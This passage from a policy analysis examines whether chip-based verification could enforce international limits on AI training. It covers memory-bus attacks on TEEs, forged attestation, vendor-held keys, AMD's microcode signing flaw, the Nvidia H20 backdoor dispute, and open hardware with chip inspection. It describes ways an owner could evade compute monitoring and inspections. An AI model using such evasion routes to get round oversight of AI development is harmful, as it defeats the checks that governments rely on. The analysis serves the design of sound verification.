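| Untrusted supply chains | The verifier may not trust the chip's designer or manufacturer | No |
| Untrusted surroundings | The owner controls the building, the power and the network | Yes, though network attacks remain |
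| Difficulty of repair | Nobody can patch most flaws in finished silicon | No, except by blocking physical access to the flaw |

Intel accepted weaker memory encryption in its server TEEs so that they could protect more memory. Outsiders found the resulting vulnerability years later, and no update can fix the chips already sold. Replacing flawed AI chips would be very expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

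They conclude that, without a major effort, governance functions built into AI chips will probably have design flaws that nobody can repair. They leave open the possibility that existing functions are secure enough for some purposes. That seems plausible for domestic regulation, where a company would have to hide the attack from its own staff and from the courts. It is hard to believe that they are secure enough for a treaty between rivals, since an attacker can break a TEE with $1,000 of second-hand equipment.

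### Is tamper evidence enough?

Ansari would settle for tamper evidence backed by inspection against states. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which cannot stop a country from breaking a seal on nuclear material but can detect the break. Baker and colleagues similarly require secure boot to be at least tamper-evident, with random chip inspections unless it is also tamper-proof. For companies and non-state groups, Ansari requires only that the hardware make cheating more expensive than compliance.

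The argument depends partly on physical attacks being slow and hard to repeat. That is true of the circuit editing Ansari had in mind, but much less true of memory-bus attacks, which use cheap, reusable equipment. Physical modification can also become an industry when it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues mention reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI work in data centres.

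Tamper evidence also depends on the attack leaving a trace. An owner could fit an interposer, steal the key and remove the interposer. Technicians routinely open servers to replace faulty memory, so signs of an opened case would prove little. Shen and Qin's attack would leave a seal untouched. Owners would therefore still have to install seals, sensors or cameras that record every opening, and separate defences would be needed against software attacks.

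With those additions, the standard is sensible. Data centres already have security cameras, and the techniques inspectors use on nuclear material would be fairly simple to adapt. Petrie and Aarne note that some Cold War seals were apparently breakable, but think an owner would struggle to defeat seals on a large share of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing.

### How many chips to inspect

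Shavit's sampling argument works for altered chips too. If an owner has altered a fraction *f* of its chips and inspectors examine *n* chosen at random, the probability that they find at least one altered chip is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1% of chips are altered and 300 are inspected at random, the probability that the sample includes at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95. This probability is about the same for a fleet of 100,000 chips as for one of ten million.

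| Share of chips altered | Inspections for a 95% chance of detection | Inspections for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |

Inspectors have to examine many chips when a small number is enough to do harm. In Gloria Z's data centre, 30 of the 10,000 GPUs (0.3%) would be enough to complete a forbidden run within a year. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one of those 30, inspectors would have to examine about 950 GPUs.

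The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered chip they inspect. If the tamper evidence is weak and they recognise an altered chip only with probability *d*, then *f* becomes *fd*. At *d* = 0.5, the 300 inspections give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. If the attack leaves no trace, *d* is zero and no number of inspections will detect it.

The choice of chips has to be actually random, because an owner who can predict it will leave those chips unaltered. An owner who gets a day's notice may swap altered chips for clean ones. Checking whole servers to save time can also make detection less likely. Suppose each server has eight GPUs and the owner has put all the altered chips in 1% of its servers. Checking 38 servers covers 304 chips, but the chance of detection is 1 − 0.99^38, or only 32%, because the chips in a server are either all altered or all clean.

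The inspectors also need a complete list to sample from, because they cannot select a chip that the owner never declared. The calculation assumes that cheating requires altering many chips, but stolen keys can remove that requirement. If the verifier has no list of processor identities, one compromised server could sign false reports for all the others. Inspecting 300 of 12,500 servers would find the compromised server only 2.4% of the time.

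### When the evidence arrives too late

A high probability of detection is of limited use if inspectors arrive after the training run has ended. One visit a year, on a random day, would fall within Gloria Z's 116-day run on 1% of the chips only 32% of the time. Monthly visits would give inspectors at least three chances to catch the run in progress, each with a 95% probability of success. But in a data centre ten times the size, the run could take 12 days, and a monthly visit would fall within it only about 40% of the time.

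Inspectors might still find the evidence afterwards, and the risk of being caught could deter a state that values the agreement more than the model. But by then the state would already have the model. Nuclear inspectors can try to account for missing material, whereas the owner of a trained model can copy it in minutes and keep it anywhere. Tamper evidence is therefore most useful when a violation takes longer than the gap between inspections, or when one hidden model would make little difference.

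Tamper evidence does not restrain an owner who no longer tries to hide the tampering. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider it sufficient for verifying past use, but not for guarantees about the future. A government that left a treaty could expel the inspectors, remove the devices and use its chips as it liked. With 100,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second at 40% efficiency, it could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 29 days, leaving the other parties that long to respond.

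A self-disabling enclosure could lengthen that period by destroying chips as the government tried to free them. The added time would depend on the cost of defeating the enclosure on each additional device once a laboratory has learned to defeat the first. Petrie and Aarne found this cost difficult to estimate from public information.

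## Why does the chip's maker have to be trusted?

A tamper-proof enclosure protects a chip from its owner, but it can't stop the maker from compromising the chip before it is enclosed. Attestation, licences and location checks all assume that the maker designed the chip honestly, kept its keys safe and signs only sound firmware. A regulator in the maker's own country may accept these assumptions, but a government that buys chips from a rival country's industry has much less reason to accept them.

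Trusting the vendor means relying on its secret design, its factory, the keys inside each chip, the certificates that authenticate those keys, its firmware signatures, and its claims about which versions are safe. Fixing a problem with one of these may not fix problems with the others.

### The design and the factory

Vendors keep the detailed designs of their chips secret. A dishonest designer could add a small circuit that switches off a licence check or leaks a key when it receives a particular string of data. Ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it, because a 128-bit trigger has about 3 × 10^38 possible values. Baker and colleagues note that hardware security research often assumes a dishonest factory, and that a dishonest designer makes the problem even harder.

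A designer could also misstate the chip's speed. Suppose a treaty allows 10^26 operations, and inspectors count them by multiplying each chip's running time by its published speed. If the chips run 25% faster than published, their owner can perform 1.25 × 10^26 operations while appearing to comply. Outsiders have a better chance of noticing this, because they can compare the chip's performance with that of known chips.

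The company that designs a chip usually doesn't manufacture it. Nvidia designs its chips and TSMC makes them, so someone at TSMC could in principle alter a circuit without Nvidia's knowledge. To find the change, an outsider would have to take chips apart and compare them with a design that Nvidia doesn't publish. The US Department of Defense has a Trusted Foundry Program for chips it needs to rely on, but US approval of a factory would not reassure the Chinese government.

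### Keys and certificates

Gloria Z finds key provenance (where a chip's keys came from) the hardest part of TEE hardware to accept. A few vendors generate the keys, fuse them into the chips, and run the certificate authorities that vouch for them. A vendor that kept copies of the keys could sign reports that appear to come from real chips. The signatures would be valid, so a verifier could detect the forgery only indirectly, for instance if one chip appeared to be running two programs at once.

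The maker could also expose the keys through carelessness. The security blog Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 a researcher named Ermolov extracted an SGX root key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. No update can fix this, because the key is stored in the chip's fuses.

The certificate authority has even more power, because it can certify a key for a chip that does not exist. The vendor could create a key pair on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a genuine chip, and use it to sign any measurement. The resulting reports would pass every check, as the reports forged in TEE.fail did. With the vendor's help, a developer could present thousands of imaginary chips running an approved program while its real chips trained something else. A list of approved processors would reveal this only if someone other than the vendor had compiled it from the actual hardware.

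The same authority can also withdraw certificates from genuine chips. If a government forced a vendor to do this to one country's chips, those chips would fail attestation, and any licence that depended on attestation would lapse. The owners would notice immediately but couldn't do much about it.

### Firmware and the list of safe versions

A vendor could sign a special version of its firmware for one customer, with the licence check removed or the operation counter altered. This version would have a different hash, so measurement should reveal it, but the verifier usually gets its list of acceptable hashes from the vendor. Baker and colleagues add that firmware in a secure boot attests to itself, so malicious firmware might hide its own changes.

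Even companies that distribute the firmware may not know what is in it. The Linux company Red Hat wrote in *CVE-2024-56161*, a notice about a flaw in AMD processors, that it has "very limited to no visibility and control" over such files from other vendors. In most cases it simply passes them on to customers.

The vendor also decides when to stop treating an old version as safe, and it can be slow to do so. Unmitigated Risk lists a 2022 study, SGX.Fail, in which vulnerable machines kept their trusted status months after the flaws became public. Vendors probably delay partly because withdrawing trust disrupts paying customers. Outsiders can check the vendor's list against published flaws, but not against flaws the vendor knows about and hasn't disclosed.

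### Malice, compulsion, money and mistakes

A false report looks the same whether or not the vendor meant to deceive, but the vendor's intent affects which remedies would help. Deliberate deception by the company's leaders seems the least likely cause, because the vendor could lose its foreign customers if caught.

A government can legally compel a chipmaker to act against its wishes. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that "the U.S. government sets policy, and NVIDIA's responsibility is to comply fully" (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026). He was discussing export controls, and any American chief executive would probably say much the same. But a foreign buyer still has to wonder what else the government might require of Nvidia, and whether the company would be free to disclose it. The same concern applies to AMD and Intel, which are also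 subject to U.S. law.

Commercial interest can make a vendor reluctant to look for problems or act on them. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of putting national security at risk to raise Nvidia's profits. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls.

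Money also affects security in more routine ways. When Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025, Nvidia had no bug bounty programme to pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Companies with such programmes rarely offer more than $100,000, about the price of three H100s, even for a critical hardware flaw.

The remaining cause is plain error, and AMD provides a well-documented example.

### AMD's example key

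AMD processors are supposed to accept new microcode only if AMD has signed it. The processor hashes the public key that comes with the update to confirm that the key is AMD's, and it hashes the update to confirm that the signature matches.

AMD computed both hashes with CMAC, a function designed to authenticate messages between parties who share a secret key. CMAC isn't a safe hash function if an attacker knows the key, because the attacker can change a message and then calculate a correction that restores the original result. Every processor that used the same key had to contain a copy, so extracting it from one processor was enough to defeat the check on all of them.

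Google's researchers found that AMD's key was an example printed in a publication by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. AMD had used it from its first Zen processors until at least the fourth generation. With the key, the researchers could create microcode that the processors accepted as AMD's own.

*Re* (Solar Designer, 2025), a post to a security mailing list, reproduced Google's advisory about an attack that loaded hostile microcode onto AMD processors. The attack needed administrator access outside the virtual machine, which anyone who owns the server has. The researchers demonstrated it by making the processor's random-number instruction return 4 every time. Hostile microcode could also have defeated SEV-SNP, the AMD technology behind WhatsApp's private AI service.

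| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | Google reports the flaw to AMD |
| 17 December 2024 | AMD gives customers a fix, under embargo |
| January 2025 | ASUS mentions the fix in its release notes, then removes the mention |
| 3 February 2025 | Google and AMD disclose the flaw |
| 5 March 2025 | Google publishes the details and its tools |
| 7 April 2025 | AMD adds its fifth generation, Zen 5, to the affected products |

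AMD rated the flaw as high severity. Its fix replaced CMAC with a secure hash function, and a virtual machine can confirm from the attestation report that the server has the update. But the fix can't show whether anyone exploited the flaw before the update. The first Zen processors went on sale in 2017, more than seven years before Google's report. During the 131 days between that report and the disclosure, most people relying on AMD's signature check were unaware of a flaw that AMD knew about.

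In a later message in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, Solar Designer attributed the flaw to a misunderstanding. On this view, the mistake was using CMAC without understanding its properties, and any other fixed key would have led to the same result, because Google had apparently extracted the key before recognising it. This is the most plausible explanation, since a company planning a back door would be unlikely to choose a key that anyone could look up. But a clever saboteur would want a flaw to look like a mistake, and outsiders can't determine intent from the flaw alone.

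The case is also evidence that outsiders can find a vendor's errors without its help. Finding this error took a skilled team at one of the world's richest technology companies, and the team had to reverse-engineer the update process. Solar Designer followed up in March with Google's conclusion that it was safe to assume such a key would not stay secret forever.

### China and the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful data-centre chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain what it called "backdoor safety risks" and to submit relevant documents.

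Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives an English version of the regulator's statement. The regulator claimed, citing American AI experts, that Nvidia's technology for tracking, locating and remotely shutting down chips was already mature. It also mentioned American lawmakers' demands for tracking features in exported chips. Tang (2025), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, noted that the regulator didn't name the experts.

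The evidence it cited therefore concerned what Nvidia could build and what Congress might require, and did not identify a back door in the H20. Even so, the suspicion was not absurd, because a bill before Congress would have required tracking and nobody in China could inspect the chip's full design.

Nvidia immediately denied that its chips had any back door that would let someone access or control them remotely. In August it published a longer answer, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identified the author as David Reber Jr., Nvidia's chief security officer and a former US government cybersecurity official. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reported that the post appeared in English and Chinese and urged American policymakers to drop their proposals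 for hardware controls.

Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips have no back doors or kill switches and should never have them. He argued that because hospitals, air-traffic systems and self-driving cars use GPUs, a built-in way to disable the chips would be a "gift to hackers and hostile actors". It would also create a single point of failure, whereas good security uses several layers of protection. He rejected the comparison with features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because those are optional software that the user controls. He said a kill switch would be more like a car dealer keeping a remote control for the buyer's parking brake.

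The post's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It offered strong encryption but let the government obtain the keys, which is called key escrow. Reber wrote that researchers found fundamental flaws in the system, that it created central weaknesses adversaries could exploit, and that government access undermined users' confidence.

### How good is Nvidia's argument?

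The argument is strongest against a remote off-switch with one controller. Anyone who stole the controller's key, or forced the controller to use it, could disable many chips at once. Petrie's embedded off-switches work without a remote command, but they also depend on a few signing keys.

This objection is weaker against controls that the buyer knows about. Reber reasonably says that there is no "good" secret back door, but the licences and location checks described earlier would be public, and a treaty could require the consent of the states that use them. The companies operating the chips might still object, so public rules don't fully answer the point about user control.

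Nvidia already holds a powerful key, the one that signs its GPUs' firmware. Its limit on cryptocurrency mining shows that a vendor can restrict what customers do with hardware they own, and that the dealer in Reber's comparison already has more control over the car than the buyer does. The limit was public, however, and was not a remote kill switch.

The Clipper chip's best-known flaw, which the cryptographer Matt Blaze published in 1994, let users keep the encryption while blocking the government's access. This supports Reber's view that the system was badly designed, but the more direct lesson for AI governance is that owners may escape a control they dislike. The government split each escrowed key between two agencies, but both were American, so the split would have done little to reassure a foreign buyer.

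A more basic problem is that Nvidia's denial can't prove anything, because a dishonest vendor would publish the same post. Nvidia also had money at stake, since it expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China. It may well be telling the truth, but its customers need a way to check.

The denial evidently didn't satisfy Beijing. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported on 12 August that Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, particularly for government or national security work. Security may not have been the only reason, since the advice also favoured Chinese chipmakers.

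In August 2025 Reber contrasted hardware controls with software used with customers' "knowledge and consent". That contrast has become harder to defend because Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is no longer optional for cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia has disclosed the tool, so this doesn't contradict the claim that the chips contain no back doors. But a buyer in Beijing could reasonably see the requirement as confirmation that Nvidia will monitor its chips when Washington wants it to.

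### Requiring more than one vendor

Requiring attestation from several vendors can reduce dependence on any one of them. How much it helps depends on whether the vendors attest to the same thing or to different parts of a system.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that each vendor has a 5% chance of being dishonest or compromised, independently of the others. If two vendors must both confirm the same fact, a false report needs both to fail:

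0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, or 0.25%

If one vouches for the CPU and the other for the GPU, and the verifier needs both parts to be sound, either failure is enough:

1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975, or about 10%

Today's combined Intel and Nvidia attestation is mostly of the second kind, which is why TEE.fail could defeat Nvidia's attestation by breaking Intel's. Apple requires two independent roots of trust for some components, which is closer to the first kind.

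The calculation also assumes that the vendors fail independently. If there is a 2% chance that one government compels every vendor, adding more vendors from the same country can't reduce the risk below 2%. Gloria Z therefore thought it would probably be unacceptable for a treaty to rely only on vendors from one country. Adding a vendor from a rival country would help much more than adding another American one.

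A verifier could also check one supplier's chips against another's. Baker and colleagues suggest running the same computation on both and comparing the results, since two back doors are unlikely to produce the same false answer unless someone has coordinated them. They propose this for hardware that the verifier operates. Repeating a whole frontier training run this way would be very expensive, but checking a random sample might be practical.

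### Dividing the keys

Under the FlexHEG proposal, *k* of *n* parties would have to sign each firmware update, so a vendor could not issue a secret version alone. A forged update would need *k* parties to collude, while any *n* − *k* + 1 parties could block a genuine one by withholding their signatures. If four of five signatures were required, any two parties could block an update, which would protect against bad rules but also let two governments delay an urgent security fix.

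The signers would have to understand the firmware, so the vendor would need to show them its source code. They would also depend on the circuit that checks their signatures. AMD's faulty signature check would have accepted forged microcode no matter how many people were supposed to approve genuine updates.

Splitting a signing key does not protect the secret inside each chip, so the parties could also witness key generation. Each chip would create its own private key during final testing, and representatives or equipment from every party would record the public key. Verifiers would accept only keys that all the parties had registered, so a vendor could no longer certify a chip that doesn't exist on its own authority. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre GPUs in 2023, or about 11,000 a day, so most of the witnessing would have to be automatic.

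Witnesses can't see inside the chip, so the vendor could rig the chip's random-number generator to produce keys that the vendor can predict, and the recorded public keys would look normal. Gloria Z suggests using physically unclonable functions to tie a chip's identity to its material. The vendor would then not need to insert a key, but it would still design the circuit that reads these functions.

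### Keeping public logs

Public logs already help with a similar problem on the web. Certificate authorities vouch for websites by issuing certificates, and a system called Certificate Transparency records these certificates in public logs. A website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

Apple applies the idea to software by publishing every production version of Private Cloud Compute in a log. Users' devices won't connect to servers whose measurements don't match the log. If chips and verifiers accepted only firmware published in such a log, a vendor couldn't give one customer a special version without leaving public evidence. Somebody would still have to examine the published firmware, because the log would not show that it was safe.

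Logs work less well for chip certificates than for website certificates. A website's owner can recognise a false certificate in its name, but a chip certificate with an invented serial number has no owner to report it. Auditors would have to compare the log with an independent count of chips leaving the factory. Even if the two matched perfectly, the vendor could still have kept copies of the private keys.

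| Remedy | Dependence it reduces | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation of the same fact by several vendors | One vendor's keys and certificates | Governments or errors that affect all the vendors |
| Split signing keys | One vendor's control of firmware updates | The circuit that checks signatures, and the keys inside chips |
| Witnessed key generation | The vendor's power to certify imaginary chips | Hidden circuits that leak or predict keys |
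| Public logs | Secret firmware versions and unrecorded certificates | Flaws in published firmware, and false entries |

Verifiers also depend on the vendor to say which versions are safe. Intel's Trust Authority checks attestations independently of the cloud provider, but it is still Intel's service. Verifiers can set stricter minimum versions than the vendor recommends, and a treaty could require vendors to report new flaws to every party at the same time. The parties could also produce their own list of expected measurements. Baker and colleagues suggest that they jointly simulate a compliant start-up inside a TEE, which would keep the prover's code private. The parties would then need to trust that TEE.

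None of these measures would reliably detect a circuit that the designer or factory had hidden in the chip. To look for one, outsiders would need the design and a way to check that the finished chips match it.

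## Would open, non-proprietary hardware remove the need to trust the maker?

If a chip's design were public, outsiders could search it for back doors without relying on the designer's word. They would still have to check whether the factory had built that design. Inspection can rule out most hidden circuits in a small security chip made with an older process, but there is no known way to check a modern AI chip without destroying it.

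Petrie and colleagues wrote that flexHEG devices would have to be "fully open source and auditable" so that all parties could trust them. Petrie and Aarne turned this into three requirements. The device must contain no back doors for secret surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it works as expected.

Researchers have set open hardware as a goal, but no treaty yet has rules about what AI chips must contain. The June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act would let officials accept on-site audits, which work just as well with closed chips. The closest precedent is commercial. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* reported that Microsoft and Google were expected to require their chip suppliers to include Caliptra, an open-source security block.

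### What "non-proprietary" covers

Non-proprietary hardware has a specification, design and firmware that anyone can inspect and reuse, and that no single company exclusively controls. Few products fully meet that definition, so it helps to check the specification, design and firmware separately.

| Part | What to check | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | Has the maker published what the chip should do? | Reviewers can't tell a back door from a feature |
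| Circuit design | Can outsiders read the code that describes the circuits? | The designer could hide a circuit |
| Firmware | Can outsiders read its source code? | Honest circuits could run dishonest software |
| Design tools and factory data | Can outsiders turn the code into a chip layout themselves? | A tool or a closed component could add something that isn't in the code |
| Reproducible builds | Does the same source always give the same result? | Reviewers can't link the code they read to the product |
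| Licence | May anyone make and modify the chip? | One company can refuse to supply it |
| Signing keys | Can someone other than the maker authorise firmware? | The maker can change how the chip behaves after the review |

A processor can follow an open specification and still have a secret design. RISC-V, for example, is a public standard for the basic instructions that a processor understands. Anyone may build a RISC-V processor and keep its circuits secret. Petrie and Aarne mention reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 RISC-V cores, though Nvidia doesn't publish the GPU's design. Keystone, an open-source framework that began at the University of California, Berkeley, lets designers build TEEs on RISC-V processors, but the designs of those processors may still be secret.

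Signing keys are harder to open up than source code, because somebody has to hold them. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip, has an ownership transfer feature that lets the buyer control firmware updates without also needing the supplier's signature. But a treaty can't let a data centre approve its own firmware, for the same reason that the Trusted Computing Group rejected an owner override. The "owner" of a shared device would have to be the group of signers the parties had agreed on.

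### Open security chips in 2026

OpenTitan is probably the most mature example. Google and its partners spent seven years developing it, and the nonprofit lowRISC maintains it. In March 2026, Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* reported that the chip was shipping in Chromebooks. Google also expected to deploy it in its data centres later that year. The Taiwanese company Nuvoton makes the chip, but others can manufacture their own. According to OpenTitan's timeline, the chip company Rivos announced in October 2025 that it had set up a root of trust based on another of the project's designs.

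Caliptra is a block of circuits inside a larger chip. Microsoft says it founded the project in 2022 with AMD, Google and Nvidia. *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance, describes a public specification with open circuit code and firmware, intended for data-centre devices including CPUs and GPUs. The CHIPS Alliance specification lists Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and AMD's server products as committed users.

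Anyone can contribute to Caliptra or build it into a chip, but the four founding companies decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. All four are American, so no Chinese company has a vote, although Chinese engineers can read the design. Caliptra also covers only a small part of each chip, so a processor can have an open root of trust while its other circuits remain secret.

Smaller companies have struggled to open every part of their chip designs. The Trezor Safe 7, a device for storing cryptocurrency keys, contains a security chip called TROPIC01. Tropic Square's *Auditable by design* calls the chip "auditable, not fully open" because it relies on licensed components, including the random-number generator and a physically unclonable function. Keeping these parts secret is awkward because a random-number generator could be rigged.

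*Baochip-1x*, a post on hardware designer Andrew Huang's blog, bunniestudios, describes a chip in which everything that can compute on data is open to inspection. TSMC manufactures the chip on a 22-nanometre process. The closed parts include the internal bus, some USB circuits and the voltage regulators. Huang argues that these are effectively wires, because data should come out the same as it went in, but acknowledges that nobody can definitively rule out a back door in them.

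Huang could afford the chip only by using spare space on a chip that another company, Crossbar, was already making. Huang estimates that open-source methods, from the factory upwards, could take more than a decade to produce economically competitive chips. That estimate covers fairly modest complete processors. Leading AI chips are much further from being open, and Petrie and Aarne describe accelerator designs as generally proprietary.

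### An open guard beside a closed accelerator

FlexHEG makes only the guarantee processor open, so the accelerator can stay proprietary. The guarantee processor acts as a guard and can be smaller and simpler than the accelerator. Its designer can publish its design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets.

This arrangement helps the verifier more than the chip's owner. The verifier worries that a closed accelerator might help its owner cheat, and the guard can check samples of the accelerator's work. The owner worries that the accelerator contains a secret off-switch. If a particular string of data triggered the switch, someone could place that string in ordinary-looking training data, and the guard would have no basis for blocking it. An open guard would therefore not have settled the Chinese regulator's suspicions about the H20.

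Petrie and Aarne suggest three ways to gain confidence in the guard itself:

- The designers could publish the design, and the parties could compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips.
- The guard could run on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. A saboteur at the factory would find it hard to predict where the important circuits would go, especially if the parties varied the layout.
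- Three manufacturers could each supply a guard. All three guards would run the same instructions, and the device would follow the majority.

Suppose each of the three guards had an independent 5% chance of being compromised. The chance that at least two were compromised would be

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

or about 0.7%, compared with 5% for a single guard. However, Petrie and Aarne warn that using several guards may increase the risk that one compromised guard could sabotage the chip. The parties would also have to stop the manufacturers from making the same mistake, for example by copying a flaw in the shared design.

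### Checking the chip in hand

A published design does not guarantee that the chip that arrives matches it. Andrew Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, recalls opening memory cards with the same brand and product name and finding very different components inside. Huang also compares several ways to look inside a chip.

| Method | What it can show | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
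| Scanning electron microscope | Individual transistors, even in the newest chips | Someone has to strip away the layers above, which destroys the chip |
| Ordinary X-rays | The size of the silicon and the position of some wires | Silicon is nearly transparent to them |
| X-ray ptychography | The pattern of transistors, without damage | It needs a light source the size of a building |
| Infrared photography | Large blocks such as memories, through the back of the chip | It can't show individual logic gates |

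The electron microscope has had the most careful public test. Puschner, Moos and colleagues, in *A Real-World Hardware Trojan Detection Case Study*, compared four chips with their design files. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the files, and the others looked for differences without knowing what he had changed or where. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres.

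The team examined more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits that perform logical operations, and got about 500 false alarms, or one in every 3,000 cells. That number is manageable on a small chip, but at the same rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce more than 300,000. The 28-nanometre process is also several generations older than those used for current AI chips.

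Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (March 2026). Their improved software caught every planted change, including the three that the earlier method had missed. But they found that some cells with different functions look alike. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells were indistinguishable by their measure, compared with one pair each at 40 and 90 nanometres and none at 65.

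To see how much this mattered, they designed a back door for Ibex, an open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. It would let any program run with full privileges. Adding it required changing only a few cells, and an inspection like the one in 2023 would not have found it. They worked with layouts and simulations and did not manufacture an altered chip. A public design like Ibex's gives no protection if someone changes it on the way to the factory.

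Designers can identify the look-alike cells in advance and avoid them at little cost. A treaty could require this for any chip the parties intend to inspect. More expensive microscopy might also distinguish some of the cells.

Dorschel and colleagues considered only attackers who swap one standard cell for another. A determined factory could instead change the doping of individual transistors, the trace chemicals that determine how they conduct, and most inspection methods would miss this. Dorschel and colleagues wrote that no practical defence is feasible against an attacker with essentially no restrictions. A state that controls its own chip factories is fairly close to being such an attacker.

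Inspecting a chip destroys it, so inspectors have to generalise from a sample. If the factory alters the master pattern for all the chips, one good sample may be enough. If it alters only 1% of them, inspectors would have to destroy about 300 to be reasonably sure of including an altered one. The parties could probably spare that many cheap guard chips, but the laboratory work would be considerable. The Ruhr University Bochum team took several thousand images for its test.

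### Looking through the back of the chip

Infrared inspection is much cheaper and leaves the chip intact. Silicon becomes transparent at infrared wavelengths just beyond the visible range. If the back of a chip is exposed, Huang can photograph its circuits with a suitable lamp and a lightly modified digital camera, even when the chip is already attached to a circuit board.

Each pixel in Huang's images covers between one and two thousandths of a millimetre. A logic gate on a 28-nanometre chip is smaller than that, so the method shows only larger structures. It can still catch some small changes when combined with self-tests. An altered chip would need extra circuitry to fake the right answers, and designers can make the tests complicated enough that this circuitry would be large enough to see.

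Huang's *On Reading SRAMs in IR Images, and Establishing Bounds on Trust* (bunniestudios, May 2026) describes using infrared imaging to find hidden memory. A designer could add a few kilobytes of memory to a chip like the Baochip-1x without noticeably changing its size or power use, and could hide it from software behind a secret code. The extra block would be obvious in an infrared image. Huang concludes that inspection leaves room for at most a few dozen bytes of hidden memory.

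The remaining gap is small but could still do harm, because a few dozen bytes could hold a copy of a cryptographic key. An attacker would also have to hide the circuits that use the memory. Huang thinks this would be so expensive that few attackers would bother. That is plausible for ordinary buyers, but less so for a government trying to defeat a treaty.

Infrared inspection also conflicts with tamper protection, because nobody can photograph the guard inside a sealed enclosure without opening the seal. Huang designed the method for people who trust no third party, especially not the vendor, and contrasts this approach with that of products such as the iPhone's secure enclave, which prioritize tamper resistance over inspection. A device shared by rivals would need both inspection and tamper resistance, so the parties would have to inspect the guard before sealing it and then rely on the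 enclosure to keep it unchanged.

### Why this doesn't yet work for AI chips

*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines whether states could jointly verify advanced chips, for example by monitoring design and manufacture together. This would expose the trade secrets that keep Nvidia and TSMC ahead of their competitors, and the two companies' home governments would probably treat the exposure as a security risk. Harack and colleagues therefore expect intense opposition unless someone finds a way to verify production without revealing the secrets.

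The alternative is to inspect finished chips, which they consider technically infeasible for the most advanced ones. A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread across dozens of layers. They know of no way to image all of this without damaging the chip, or to prove that two chips are identical, so testing dozens of chips gives no guarantee about the next one.

Sampling chips is not an adequate defence if one altered chip could compromise the whole system, for example by leaking data from inside a group of chips that trust one another. This is a good reason to limit the number of components that the parties must trust.

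Simpler chips are easier to verify. People can already reliably image single-layer chips with much larger features, although such chips would be slower. Harack and colleagues suggest that states either find an acceptable way to make advanced chips together or avoid having to trust those chips. They cite flexHEG as an example of the second approach.

Even a simple guard would take time to develop. Harack and colleagues compare it to the equipment that verified Soviet missiles under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which engineers began developing years before the treaty was signed. Rival states might also have to design the new hardware together, to keep either side from adding a way around the rules.

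### Proving the design correct

Reviewers can miss flaws in a public design, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a circuit gives the right answer for every input. It could also prove that no string of data, however long or unlikely, makes a processor grant privileges that it should refuse.

OpenTitan has unusually thorough tests. Google reports that more than 40,000 run every night and that they cover over 90% of the design's functions and code. But coverage measures only whether the tests have exercised each part of the design at least once. A secret trigger could be in a part that the tests exercise constantly but never with the input that activates it.

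Closed products can have formal proofs too. Petrie and Aarne note that the security logic on some of the small processors inside Nvidia's GPUs appears to be formally verified. Outsiders can't repeat the verification without the code, so they have to trust Nvidia's account of the result. With an open design, a rival government could check the proof with software its own engineers had written.

The main obstacle to formal verification has been cost, because specialists have had to write much of each proof by hand. AI systems can now write long proofs that a computer checks. Nobody needs to trust the AI, since the checker rejects any proof with an invalid step. This should make it much cheaper to verify a small guard, but how much it would save on a complete security chip is unclear.

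People still have to decide what to prove, and they can choose the wrong property. With AMD's faulty signature check, engineers could have proved that the circuit calculated CMAC correctly, and attackers could still have forged microcode, because CMAC was the wrong function for the job. A useful proof would have had to show that nobody without AMD's private key could get an update accepted.

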